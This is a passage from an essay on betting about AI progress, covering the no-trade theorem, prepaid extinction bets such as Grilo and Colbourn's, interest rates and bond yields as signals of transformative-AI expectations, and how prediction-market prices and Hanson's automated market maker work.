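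In their model, the supply of a risky asset also varies at random, so uninformed traders who see a high price cannot tell whether it comes from good news or a short supply. Anyone who pays to learn the news can profit from this uncertainty, and more traders pay until the profit just covers the cost of the information. Prices then reveal only part of what the informed traders know. Extra randomness in supply does not make prices less informative in this model, because it attracts just enough additional informed traders to compensate.

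### What makes trade possible again

People do bet on AI, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. For example, the two sides may have different priors. Suppose the buyer in the example had started at 70% and the seller at 40%. Their signals still cancel out, which returns her to 70% and him to 40%, so both would be happy to trade at 55 cents. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows for different priors, but it assumes that people have already made all the bets they want to make based on those priors, and two strangers who meet on a forum have not made those bets.

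Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that different priors are not enough for trade if both sides' rationality is common knowledge. They also find that trade becomes possible once one side suspects, even slightly, that the other is irrational. People who argue about AI in public usually suspect this of their opponents.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose each person believes that their own signal is right 80% of the time and the other's only 70%. If her signal supports the claim and his opposes it, she ends at 63% and he ends at 37%, so they can trade at any price in between. But *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices* (Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos, 2017) shows that overconfidence explains little trade in a large market. An overconfident trader still understands that the price combines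 many other people's signals, and that her own adds little to them.

Eyster and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that people do not consider what they could learn from the price. In the example, she would buy at 60 cents without wondering why he was selling. In their model, this neglect produces more trade per person as the market grows.

Laboratory experiments support this explanation, at least for beginners. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2008), Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues gave each participant one clue about an asset's value and let pairs trade for 30 rounds. In some markets, both sides of every trade also received a commission, which gave them a reason to trade. The other markets had no commission, and the theory predicted no trade. At first, people traded about as much in both kinds of market. Trade then fell substantially in the markets without a commission, partly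 because losses made people more cautious.

In a similar bargaining experiment by Carrillo and Palfrey, people traded between 16% and 32% of the time when a trade could not benefit both sides. Someone who bets on AI once every year or two and waits years for the result gets far less practice than Angrisani's participants, and probably learns more slowly.

Even a careful trader can buy when enough sellers have motives other than private information. Some potential sellers might own shares in AI companies and sell "yes" contracts as insurance, because the money would offset some of their losses if the system failed the test. Suppose these people have no private signal and will always sell at 60 cents. If they make up half of the potential sellers, about 70% of the offers the buyer receives will come from them, since people with a private signal sell only when it is "no". A contract offered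 to her is then worth 64 cents on average, so she can buy it at 60. If fewer than about 30% of potential sellers want insurance, she should not buy.

People who bet for fun or publicity help in the same way, as long as they don't choose their side because of private information. Lubensky and Smith (2014) argue in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem* that fully rational people may also trade to find out how good they are at it, then stop if they turn out to be bad. A forecaster new to AI might reasonably make a few small bets for this reason, even if each has a slightly negative expected value.

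Much of this trade depends on someone making a mistake or accepting an expected loss. Marginal Revolution describes this as a paradox, because a market's price is informative only if there is plenty of trading, yet much of that trading is irrational. An outside subsidy can replace the irrational traders. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes an automated trader, funded by someone who wants the information, that lets people profit from revealing what they know.

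### Betting against people who have seen the results

Adverse selection is most serious for claims about what an AI company will announce in the next few weeks. Manifold's market on the olympiad medal, for example, stood at 45% a few days before the 2025 contest. Staff at OpenAI and Google presumably knew how their unreleased models did on practice problems, and within days some of them knew the contest scores. An outsider who had studied every published result could still have been betting against someone who knew the scores.

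Outsiders also cannot avoid the problem by always betting on slow progress. Staff may know that a model has failed its tests or that the company has postponed a release, in which case the traders with inside information would bet "no". On an anonymous exchange, outsiders cannot tell which side has inside information until the price moves.

The advantage of private information shrinks as the deadline gets further away. Brundage had recently left OpenAI when he and Marcus made their bet, so Marcus had reason to wonder what Brundage had seen there. But the bet ran for three years, and knowing about a model due in early 2025 would have helped Brundage much less than it would have in a three-month bet. Marcus also knew who he was betting against and could ask him questions.

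### Disagreements that disclosure would not end

Many public disagreements about AI do not depend on private information. Marcus and Alexander could look at the same pictures and still disagree about whether AI had mastered compositionality, and Barnett could have agreed with his opponents' forecasts of test scores but disagreed about what would follow.

Aumann's theorem does not rule out disagreements like these, because the two sides do not have a common prior and so would draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Their priors can reasonably differ when a technology has no close precedent to start from.

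Eyster and colleagues' model suggests that making all private information public would separate the two kinds of disagreement. People who had been trading because they ignored what others knew would stop, while people who disagreed about how reliable the information was would continue. Gagnon-Bartsch, in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, finds that if a trade benefits two people with different priors, a trade in the same direction can still benefit both after they swap their private information. An optimist about AI who buys "yes" from a sceptic may therefore have no private information that favours "yes", and might still want to buy if he knew only what the sceptic knows.

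Each side has to guess whether the other has private information or only a different opinion, and this can prevent a bet even when they really disagree. Suppose a woman and a man read the same published evidence, and she gives an AI milestone a 60% chance while he gives it 40%. Each thinks there is a one in four chance that anyone ready to bet a large sum against them has seen an unreleased result. She thinks a result that made him want to bet against the milestone would lower its chance to 10%, and he thinks one that made her want to bet on it would raise its chance to 90%.

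If he offers to sell, her estimate falls to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. If she offers to buy, his rises to 52.5%. She will pay at most 47.5 cents and he will accept no less than 52.5 cents, so no price suits them both. They can still keep publishing 60% and 40%, because each attributes the other's stated opinion to a different reading of the evidence and suspects private information only when the other is willing to risk a large sum.

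With these numbers, any suspicion above 20% would stop the trade. If the two could convince each other that they had seen nothing unpublished, both could expect to gain at any price between 40 and 60 cents, provided they did not have to lock up their stakes for years.

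## Bets on outcomes in which money loses its value

Even when two bettors trust each other and have seen the same evidence, the one betting on transformative AI may have no use for her winnings. Transformative AI would either kill everyone or make the world far richer. Nobody can collect a bet after human extinction, and another $1,000 means little to someone who is already very rich. A sceptic who bets against transformative AI avoids this problem, because he wins only if life goes on much as before.

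### Winnings that come too late

Suppose a woman gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and someone offers her an even-money bet of $1,000 that it will. Her expected gain in dollars is 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000, or $200. But if she expects this AI to kill everyone, the $1,000 she might win is worthless to her, and she still has a 40% chance of losing $1,000, so the bet costs her $400 on average. She would have just as good a reason to refuse if her opponent staked $1 million against her $1,000, even though her expected gain in dollars would be almost $600,000.

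If she instead expects AI to make everyone ten times as rich, an extra dollar in that future is worth about as much to her as 10 cents today, under the logarithmic model behind the Kelly rule.

| What she thinks is 60% likely | Expected gain in dollars | What winning $1,000 is worth to her | What the bet is worth to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary event | $200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Everyone becomes ten times as rich | $200 | $100 | −$340 |
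| Everyone dies | $200 | Nothing | −$400 |

The last column shows her expected utility, which weights each outcome by how much the money would matter to her.

Longer odds do help if she expects to be rich, but her opponent would have to stake more than $6,667 against her $1,000. Suppose he offers $5,000 and she refuses. The usual break-even formula gives 1,000/6,000, or 17%, so an observer might conclude that she puts the chance of transformative AI below 17%, when she actually puts it at 60%.

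Bets on milder changes largely avoid this distortion. MacAskill's side wins the bet on US growth if output per person rises 15%, and in the same model a dollar would then still be worth 87 cents.

### Paying the believer first

The sceptic can solve the problem by paying the believer at the start. The believer then spends the money while it is still useful and repays a larger sum if the date passes without the disaster she predicted.

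In spring 2024, Vasco Grilo, the sceptic with the standing offer, proposed a bet about the end of the world to Greg Colbourn. It was similar to a smaller bet that Caplan had already made with Yudkowsky. Colbourn supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. He thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

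Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo named The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

Grilo counted the wait as 3.67 years, and doubling money in that time takes a return of 20.8% a year above inflation. He compared this with a global share fund earning 5% above inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. To match the fund, he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, and he expected about 90%.

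Colbourn put his chance of not having to repay at about half, but his median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so he expected a small loss on average. He accepted because he thought $10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. He also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. One reader complained that making losing bets for publicity makes bets in general a worse guide to what people believe.

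The terms show very little about Grilo's view of extinction. Anyone who trusted Colbourn completely and gave extinction less than a 40% chance would have done better with this bet than with the share fund. Grilo's estimate was far below 40%, so his main risk was that Colbourn would survive but not pay.

### Default, collateral and the price of a loan

Default is a particular worry with a prepaid bet, because someone who expects to die soon has little reason to protect his savings or reputation. One commenter thought a believer might rationally spend everything on preventing the disaster and deal with his damaged reputation if the world survived. Colbourn replied that his reputation was worth more to him than the stake, though he accepted that strangers might not believe him.

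Escrow would remove the risk of default but defeat the purpose of the bet. To receive €10,000, Colbourn would have to lock up €20,000. He could instead donate €10,000 himself, keep the rest and owe nothing. A prepaid bet therefore helps a believer only if he can promise money he cannot easily spend today, such as future income or the value of a house. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using his rental house as security, but he had heard such a contract would probably be unenforceable. Several other readers wanted to take Grilo's side, but Colbourn said guaranteeing the repayment was the difficult part.

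A prepaid bet is also effectively a loan. Grilo gave Colbourn money in 2024 and expects more back at the end of 2027. A bank could have lent him money on the same basis, and it too would collect nothing if everyone had died. Colbourn's estimate of the probability of extinction, however high, therefore reduces the expected cost of both debts equally. As one critic pointed out to him, he should never accept worse terms from a sceptic than he could get from a bank.

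Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular, despite his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, though the rate might rise above 15%. Over the period of the bet, a €10,000 loan would grow to €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, less than the €20,000 plus inflation he owes Grilo. But the lender could sell his collateral if its price fell by half, whereas Grilo asked for no collateral.

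The terms of such a bet therefore depend largely on the borrower's credit. If a believer can borrow from a bank at 8%, no sceptic can charge him more, whether the believer thinks extinction is 20% or 90% likely. An observer can learn something about extinction from interest rates only in a market where enough people borrow and lend that their beliefs could change the rate.

### Interest rates as a bet on the future

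In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the government bond market lets people bet on outcomes in which money loses its value. Their simplest example is a person who believes humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year. If she borrows $10 for a year at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because she may be dead when the loan is due. She should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. People who expect to be very rich next year also have a reason to borrow now, or at least to save less. If enough people held either belief, there would be less money to lend and interest rates would rise.

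A standard equation called the Ramsey rule expresses this argument:

r = ρ + m + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, m is the yearly risk of death, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In the logarithmic model γ is 1, so someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

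With impatience at 1% and no added risk of death, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If someone knows her income will be 30% higher next year, a dollar then is worth only 1/1.30 as much to her as a dollar today, or 77 cents, and her impatience lowers that to 76 cents. She will therefore lend a dollar today only if she gets about $1.31 back next year. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the rate at either level of growth.

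They use 30% because *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines "aligned" transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above that figure. The paper defines "unaligned" AI as technology that causes human extinction. Expecting either would raise the real interest rate, so an observer does not need to know which one investors expect.

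Actual rates were much lower than the equation gives for either case. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%.

Chow and colleagues also built a model that accounts for uncertainty about AI. It takes its yearly chances of transformative AI from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date in 2020 was 2050. The model assumes that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8% to 30%. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because money loses most of its value either way.

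The model's 2.8% was above the actual 1.6%, so it overstates rates even without AI. The paper attributes this to the model's simplicity and relies on the 3-point difference instead.

They also needed evidence that real interest rates follow expected growth in practice. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The authors warn that these periods overlap and that the link may not be causal. Their 2023 paper adds surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries and a test based on news about patents. The June 2026 version again finds that real rates rise with growth expectations across countries, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026). Several earlier studies had found a weak or negative link.

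They found almost no direct evidence on how people respond to the risk of extinction, so they relied on studies of how people respond to their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people invest less in the future when they expect to live less long, but someone who expects only their own death can still leave money to their children.

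The authors concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and were not pricing it as very likely even within 30 to 50. They acknowledged that the markets might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a fortune. Halperin still held this view on 31 March 2026, when he recorded the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it far too low to suggest that investors expected 30% growth.

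### How strong a belief would have to be

Real interest rates are better at ruling out strong beliefs than weak ones. Suppose investors think a bond's payout may be worthless to them because transformative AI will arrive first, and nothing else about the economy changes. They will want a higher rate to make up for it:

| Chance that money is worthless before the bond pays | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
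| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8 points |

If investors gave transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years, the 10-year rate would be far higher than in the data, where it never exceeded 5%. The effect of a 10% chance could easily go unnoticed. In 2022, the 30-year rate rose by two percentage points, as much as it would if investors suddenly saw a 45% chance of money becoming worthless within 30 years. Chow and colleagues attributed that rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks, which seems right, but rate changes from such ordinary news could hide a large shift in expectations about AI.

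The argument is therefore persuasive against the claim that most investors confidently expect transformative AI within a decade. It is much less useful for judging whether they see a one in ten chance of it, a probability many people would consider alarming.

Halperin similarly told Mercatus that even growth of 5% a year would be "astounding" but hard to detect in interest rates. He also thought AI companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably pushing rates up already. A future rise in rates might therefore come from this borrowing, even if investors don't expect AI to transform the economy.

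### Whether a believer can profit by correcting the rate

The most important objection is that investors who know the rate is wrong cannot profit from correcting it. Bond prices fall when rates rise, so an investor can bet on rising rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated that a 3-point rise in rates would cut the price of one inflation-linked bond fund by about 60%.

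But a critic of their argument pointed out that this trade pays only if other people change their minds while money still matters. He imagined a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The money is worthless by then, so no one should want to be the machine's last buyer. The same reasoning rules out each earlier buyer, so the machine is worthless today even if everyone knows that transformative AI is coming. The no-trade theorem depends on traders suspecting that the other side knows something they don't, but here the believer has no reason to trade even if no one has private information.

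The believer can still save less and spend more, but one investor's spending hardly affects global saving, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the world's yearly output. The critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving habits to move interest rates. He concluded that rates reflect the views of prosperous households more than those of the best-informed investors.

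A commenter on the original post added that a professional trader who bets on extinction would die if he were right, and would be embarrassed and lose his job if he were wrong. Even a trader who knew the date of extinction might not expect his colleagues to follow him in time.

Chow and colleagues answered that anyone with an advantage in a market believes something others have not yet understood, and that many people in finance were already thinking about AGI. They argued that a believer would lose the profit only if markets were slow to notice and AI then became overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, and they agreed that the trade was less attractive to someone who expected both. They added that borrowing to spend now does not depend on the market ever correcting itself. This is true for an individual, but Colbourn's trouble with banks shows that a believer may not be able to borrow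 much, and what he does borrow barely affects interest rates.

The objection is strongest for sudden extinction. If AI visibly transforms the economy for five years first, other investors will have time to react and a believer will have time to spend the profits. An investor can also make money from rising rates without being right about AI. The authors roughly estimate that a rise as large as the one between the end of 2022 and March 2026 would have cut the fund's price by about 23%, but Halperin attributes that rise mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

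Other readers doubted that the market contained many believers. One commenter, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, wrote that nobody in that market was discussing a huge AI-driven increase in growth, and that bond yields would be unlikely to reflect the idea even if it became accepted. The topic is now less obscure, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the US Federal Reserve have debated how AI will affect interest rates.

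### Why share prices are a poor substitute

Investors who expect powerful AI soon can buy shares in the companies that build it. One commenter knew many who did so because they expected better returns than from bonds and thought property would probably still matter after powerful AI arrived. The stock market may therefore seem a more natural place to look for their beliefs.

Share prices are hard to interpret because they could move either way. A higher chance of extinction lowers them, while the prospect of enormous profits raises them, so the two effects can cancel out. Even good news about growth can push prices in both directions, because it raises both future dividends and the interest rate that investors use to value them.

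If a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy, its share price is roughly next year's dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the gap is 1%, so the shares cost 100 times the dividend whether the economy grows by 2% or by 30%. If γ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 3% raises the interest rate from 5% to 7%. The gap widens from 3% to 4%, and the price falls from 33 times the dividend to 25. An AI company's shares could still rise sharply if its profits grew faster than the economy, but the rise would mostly reflect what investors thought of the company.

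### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors can express beliefs about transformative AI through bonds, bond yields should respond to AI news. A bond's yield is its annual return at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

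Yields fell, although by the simple theory news of faster progress should raise them. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields were still lower six weeks later. Andrews and Farboodi had reported the same pattern in an earlier version that covered about half as many releases.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so the two economists repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many bonds tested. For 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%. When they instead shifted the yield data in time relative to the releases, the figures were 8% and 15%. The evidence that yields fall close to a release is fairly good, but weaker that the fall lasts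 six weeks.

Because not every release is good news about AI progress, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around each one. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Around the other 13, the changes were smaller, and chance could easily explain them. The result held when they removed any single release, but lost statistical significance when they removed certain pairs or groups of three.

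In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. For that to be right, investors would have had to start out believing there was at least a 2.93% chance each year of an outcome in which money is worthless, or about 59% over 30 years, and then lose that belief as AI improved. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

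Comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out in the same year provides a partial check on this explanation. If money becomes worthless, both bonds are worthless, so a change in the probability of that outcome alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. For long-term bonds, the ratio moved. A change in the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and investors may also have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

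### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Several economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even when investors expect faster growth. One is that the people who buy safe bonds may not expect to share in that growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls to almost zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, so those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to be poorer and want to save more.

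In 2023, Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to weaken their result but not reverse it. They argued that the richest investors influence prices most, and that 30% growth would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. Maresca's result depends on who owns what, so it does not settle the matter, but it shows that the direction of the effect is open to dispute.

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) describes an economy in which optimism about AI first raises the real interest rate, because investors need money to build. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy ends up with more capital, higher wages and a lower rate. Andrews and Farboodi also connect his work to the simpler explanation that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI, which pushes rates down.

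A third explanation for the falling yields is about government finances. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, argues that faster growth would make it easier for the American government to repay its debts, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower return. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but its price mostly followed its usual path.

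There is also evidence that the kind of model matters. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open ones. The pace of AI progress alone would not easily explain this difference, but who profits from that progress might.

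The event study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. But it weakens the inference that low rates mean investors don't expect transformative AI, because rates moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted. The study measures only how yields changed around releases, so it can't show how likely investors think transformative AI is.

### Disbelief or no way to bet

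Interest rates could be low because investors think transformative AI is unlikely, or because many investors expect it but have no useful way to act on that belief.

Claims that resolve while money still has its value can help show whether long-term interest rates are low because investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth, or because the bond market doesn't reflect their beliefs. A person who expects explosive growth in the 2030s should also expect early signs a few years before, such as a surge in AI revenue or in output per person. Bets on these signs can pay her while the money is still useful. If investors also put low odds on the early signs, they probably don't expect extinction or explosive growth. If they put high odds on them while long-term interest rates stay low, the bond market may not reflect their beliefs, or they may expect impressive AI that leads to neither outcome.

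According to Andrews and Farboodi, Metaculus users consistently gave more than a 95% chance to human-level AI before 2040 from the autumn of 2023, yet long-term interest rates stayed within their historical range. The forecasters had no money at stake and so did not have to worry about being paid after the event. The gap therefore fits the idea that bond prices cannot reflect the belief. But human-level AI is a much weaker claim than growth of 30% a year, and Metaculus forecasters are not the people who set bond prices.

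The believers' own finances would help explain the gap. If people who expect extinction or riches by 2035 borrow heavily and stop saving for retirement, a market full of them would have high interest rates, and today's low rates suggest that there are few of them. If they keep saving like everyone else, rates could stay low even if most investors agreed with them. A survey of bond investors' AI forecasts and savings plans could test this directly.

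## How prediction markets form a price and who trades in them

Someone who expects AI to transform the world can still bet on early signs of that change, and an observer can read the market prices of those bets as probabilities. Reading them this way is reasonable only if trading has combined people's opinions sensibly, which depends on who trades, how much they stake and how long they wait to be paid.

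### Whose opinion a price represents

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, give the usual reason for trusting the price, which is that in an efficient market it is the best available forecast, and adding polls or other public information would not improve it. The market can be efficient even if some traders are foolish, as long as others are ready to profit from their mistakes.

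Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that this was an assumption, not a result. In his simple model, the price need not even equal the traders' average opinion. The traders care only about expected value, so each bets their whole budget on "yes" if they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and on "no" if they think it less likely.

Suppose every trader bets the same amount and "yes" costs 70 cents. Each "yes" contract needs a matching "no" at 30 cents, so buyers of "yes" must supply 70% of the money. The price therefore stays at 70 cents when 70% of traders think the chance of "yes" is above 70%.

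But this does not show how far above 70% they put it. If those traders were certain of the event and the others put it just below 70%, the average opinion would be about 91%. If they put it barely above 70% and the others thought it impossible, the average would be about 49%. In general, for a price P, the average lies between P² and 2P − P²:

| Price of "yes" | Lowest possible average opinion | Highest possible average opinion |
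| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 cents | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 70 cents | 49% | 91% |
| 95 cents | 90% | 99.8% |

Letting traders learn from the price may not improve it. Manski shows that if all traders move their beliefs halfway towards the price, each is still on the same side of it and makes the same trade, so the price stays where it was.

These wide ranges depend on people staking everything they have on a slight disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders, who value money by its logarithm, as in the Kelly rule. A trader with wealth W who gives the event a probability q then wants to buy

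contracts = W × (q − P) / (P × (1 − P))

Each trader's demand is proportional to the gap between their probability and the price. They buy if their probability is above the price and sell if it is below. When purchases and sales balance, the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

Suppose one trader has $1,000 and thinks the event is 80% likely, while another has $3,000 and thinks it is 40% likely. At 50 cents, the first wants to buy 1,200 contracts for $600, and the second wants to sell that many. The average of their opinions is 50% when weighted by wealth, compared with a simple average of 60%. In Manski's model, the same two people would trade at 40 cents. The first would spend all $1,000, and the second would be willing to sell because he thinks 40 cents is a fair price.

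Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other kinds of risk aversion. When traders' opinions were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was usually within about a point of their average. The gap grew when opinions varied more and when the event was very likely or very unlikely. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, reached a similar conclusion using levels of risk aversion from studies of real people.

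Wolfers and Zitzewitz used the contract on President Bush's re-election in 2004 as a real example. It cost 55 cents on the eve of the vote, when polls showed that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. They tried several distributions of opinion that fitted both figures, and the average estimate of his chances was always close to 55%. This was an easy case, because almost any kind of risk aversion gives an accurate price when opinions are centred near 50%.

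Their model describes behaviour better than Manski's, since few people bet everything on a small disagreement. But opinions about AI can differ by far more than ten points. Grilo and Colbourn's estimates of the risk of extinction, for example, differed by a factor of millions. If traders in a market disagreed that much, the price could be far from their average opinion and would depend heavily on which of them had more money.

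Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because defenders of prediction markets claim that prices predict well, not that they equal the average opinion. That is a fair answer, but it makes the case for markets depend on how well their prices have predicted events. A market is well calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can fail for practical reasons that neither model includes, such as the cost of trading.

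### A gap between the buying and selling prices

Both models assume that everyone can trade at a single price. Real markets can differ, as Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows. Its traders choose among eight outcomes for the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. On 4 November 2026, the leading outcome was $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. "Yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a guaranteed dollar.

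Buying "yes" made sense only for someone who put the chance above 68.3%, and buying "no" only for someone who put it below 62.7% (a chance above 37.3% of a different outcome). Anyone in between had no reason to buy either, even before fees, so new evidence that moved someone's estimate from 63% to 68% would still have given her no reason to trade.

Polymarket displayed a headline probability of 65.5%, halfway between those limits. Elsewhere it gave 68% and 62.8% for the same outcome. Quoting only one of these figures makes the market look more precise than it was.

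The gap matters more for unlikely outcomes. For a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, "yes" cost 11.1 cents and "no" cost 96.8 cents, so the prices were consistent with either a 4% or an 11% chance. Buying "yes" on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14, although only one could pay out.

Sellers leave gaps like these partly to protect themselves against adverse selection, since whoever accepts an offer to sell might be a banker working on the share sale. Competition among sellers would bring the price down, but this market had only $319,365 of trading in eleven weeks, including $67,976 on the leading outcome.

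### Hanson's automated trader

Hanson's sponsored automated trader is a program that can trade when nobody else will. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives it a rule that raises its price as people buy and limits how much it can lose.

Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain how to run such a program with a cost function, which records how much traders have spent in total. For Hanson's rule with n possible outcomes, the function is

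C = b × ln(e^(s₁/b) + e^(s₂/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b))

Here s₁ is the number of contracts that traders hold on the first outcome, s₂ the number on the second, and so on. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm, and the sponsor chooses b. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of outcome i is the cost per contract of a very small purchase:

price of i = e^(sᵢ/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + e^(s₂/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b))

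The prices always add up to one dollar.

Suppose b is 100, the outcomes are "yes" and "no", and nobody has bought anything. Both prices are 50 cents, and C is 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. A trader who thinks "yes" is 80% likely buys "yes" contracts until their price reaches 80 cents. At that price, the "yes" term in the formula is four times the "no" term, so she buys 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 contracts. C rises to 100 × ln 5, or $160.94, and she pays the difference, about $91.60. Her first contract costs about 50 cents and her last about 80, for an average of 66 cents.

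If the event happens, she collects $138.60, a profit of $47. If it doesn't, she loses the $91.60. If her 80% estimate is right, her expected gain is 0.8 × $47 − 0.2 × $91.60, or about $19.30, which the sponsor funds. She does best by stopping when the price reaches her estimate, because any further contract would cost more than the 80 cents she thinks it is worth.

Her $47 profit equals 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), where 0.8 is the probability she gave the event and 0.5 is the market's probability. This uses the same score as Christiano and Yudkowsky, and the program pays her $69.31 for each bit by which her score exceeds the market's.

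The sponsor's cost depends only on the starting price and the final price, however many people trade in between. If a second trader raises the price from 80 to 95 cents and the event happens, the sponsor loses $47 to the first trader and $17.19 to the second, for a total of $64.19. The sponsor would have lost the same amount to a single trader who moved the price from 50 to 95 cents.

When all outcomes start at the same price, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln n. That is $69.31 for two outcomes, or $208 for a contract with eight, like the one on Anthropic. The sponsor can lose more if the starting prices are unequal. For example, if "yes" starts at 10 cents and traders correctly push it to a dollar, the sponsor loses $230.

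Chen and Pennock point out that this subsidy gets around the no-trade theorem, since traders as a group can expect to profit. The buying and selling prices are also the same for very small trades. If the program had quoted 65.5 cents for the Anthropic outcome, a trader who thought it was 66% likely could have expected to gain by buying. But with b at 100, her expected gain would have been about half a cent, too little to pay for researching the question.

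She would earn more with a larger b. Moving the price from 50 to 51 cents costs a trader about $2 when b is 100 and about $200 when b is 10,000, so with the larger b she could buy many more contracts before the price reached her estimate. But the sponsor's maximum loss would also rise, to $6,931. Chen and Pennock show that no other rule in the family they study can offer more liquidity at every price for the same maximum loss.

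Hanson's rule can also handle combinations of events. If a sponsor pays for forecasts of rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, traders can also bet that if it rains on Monday, it will rain on Tuesday, without increasing the sponsor's expected cost. Such a bet doesn't change the market's estimate of the chance of rain on Monday. Many questions about AI have the same conditional form. With many events, however, the program may need far too much computing power to update its prices.

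### Savers, gamblers and professionals

Few people or institutions sponsor forecasts this way, so most markets need traders who bring their own money. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish, Works in Progress, 2024) argues that savers, gamblers and professional traders ("sharps") supply the money in other markets, and that prediction markets have little to offer any of these groups.

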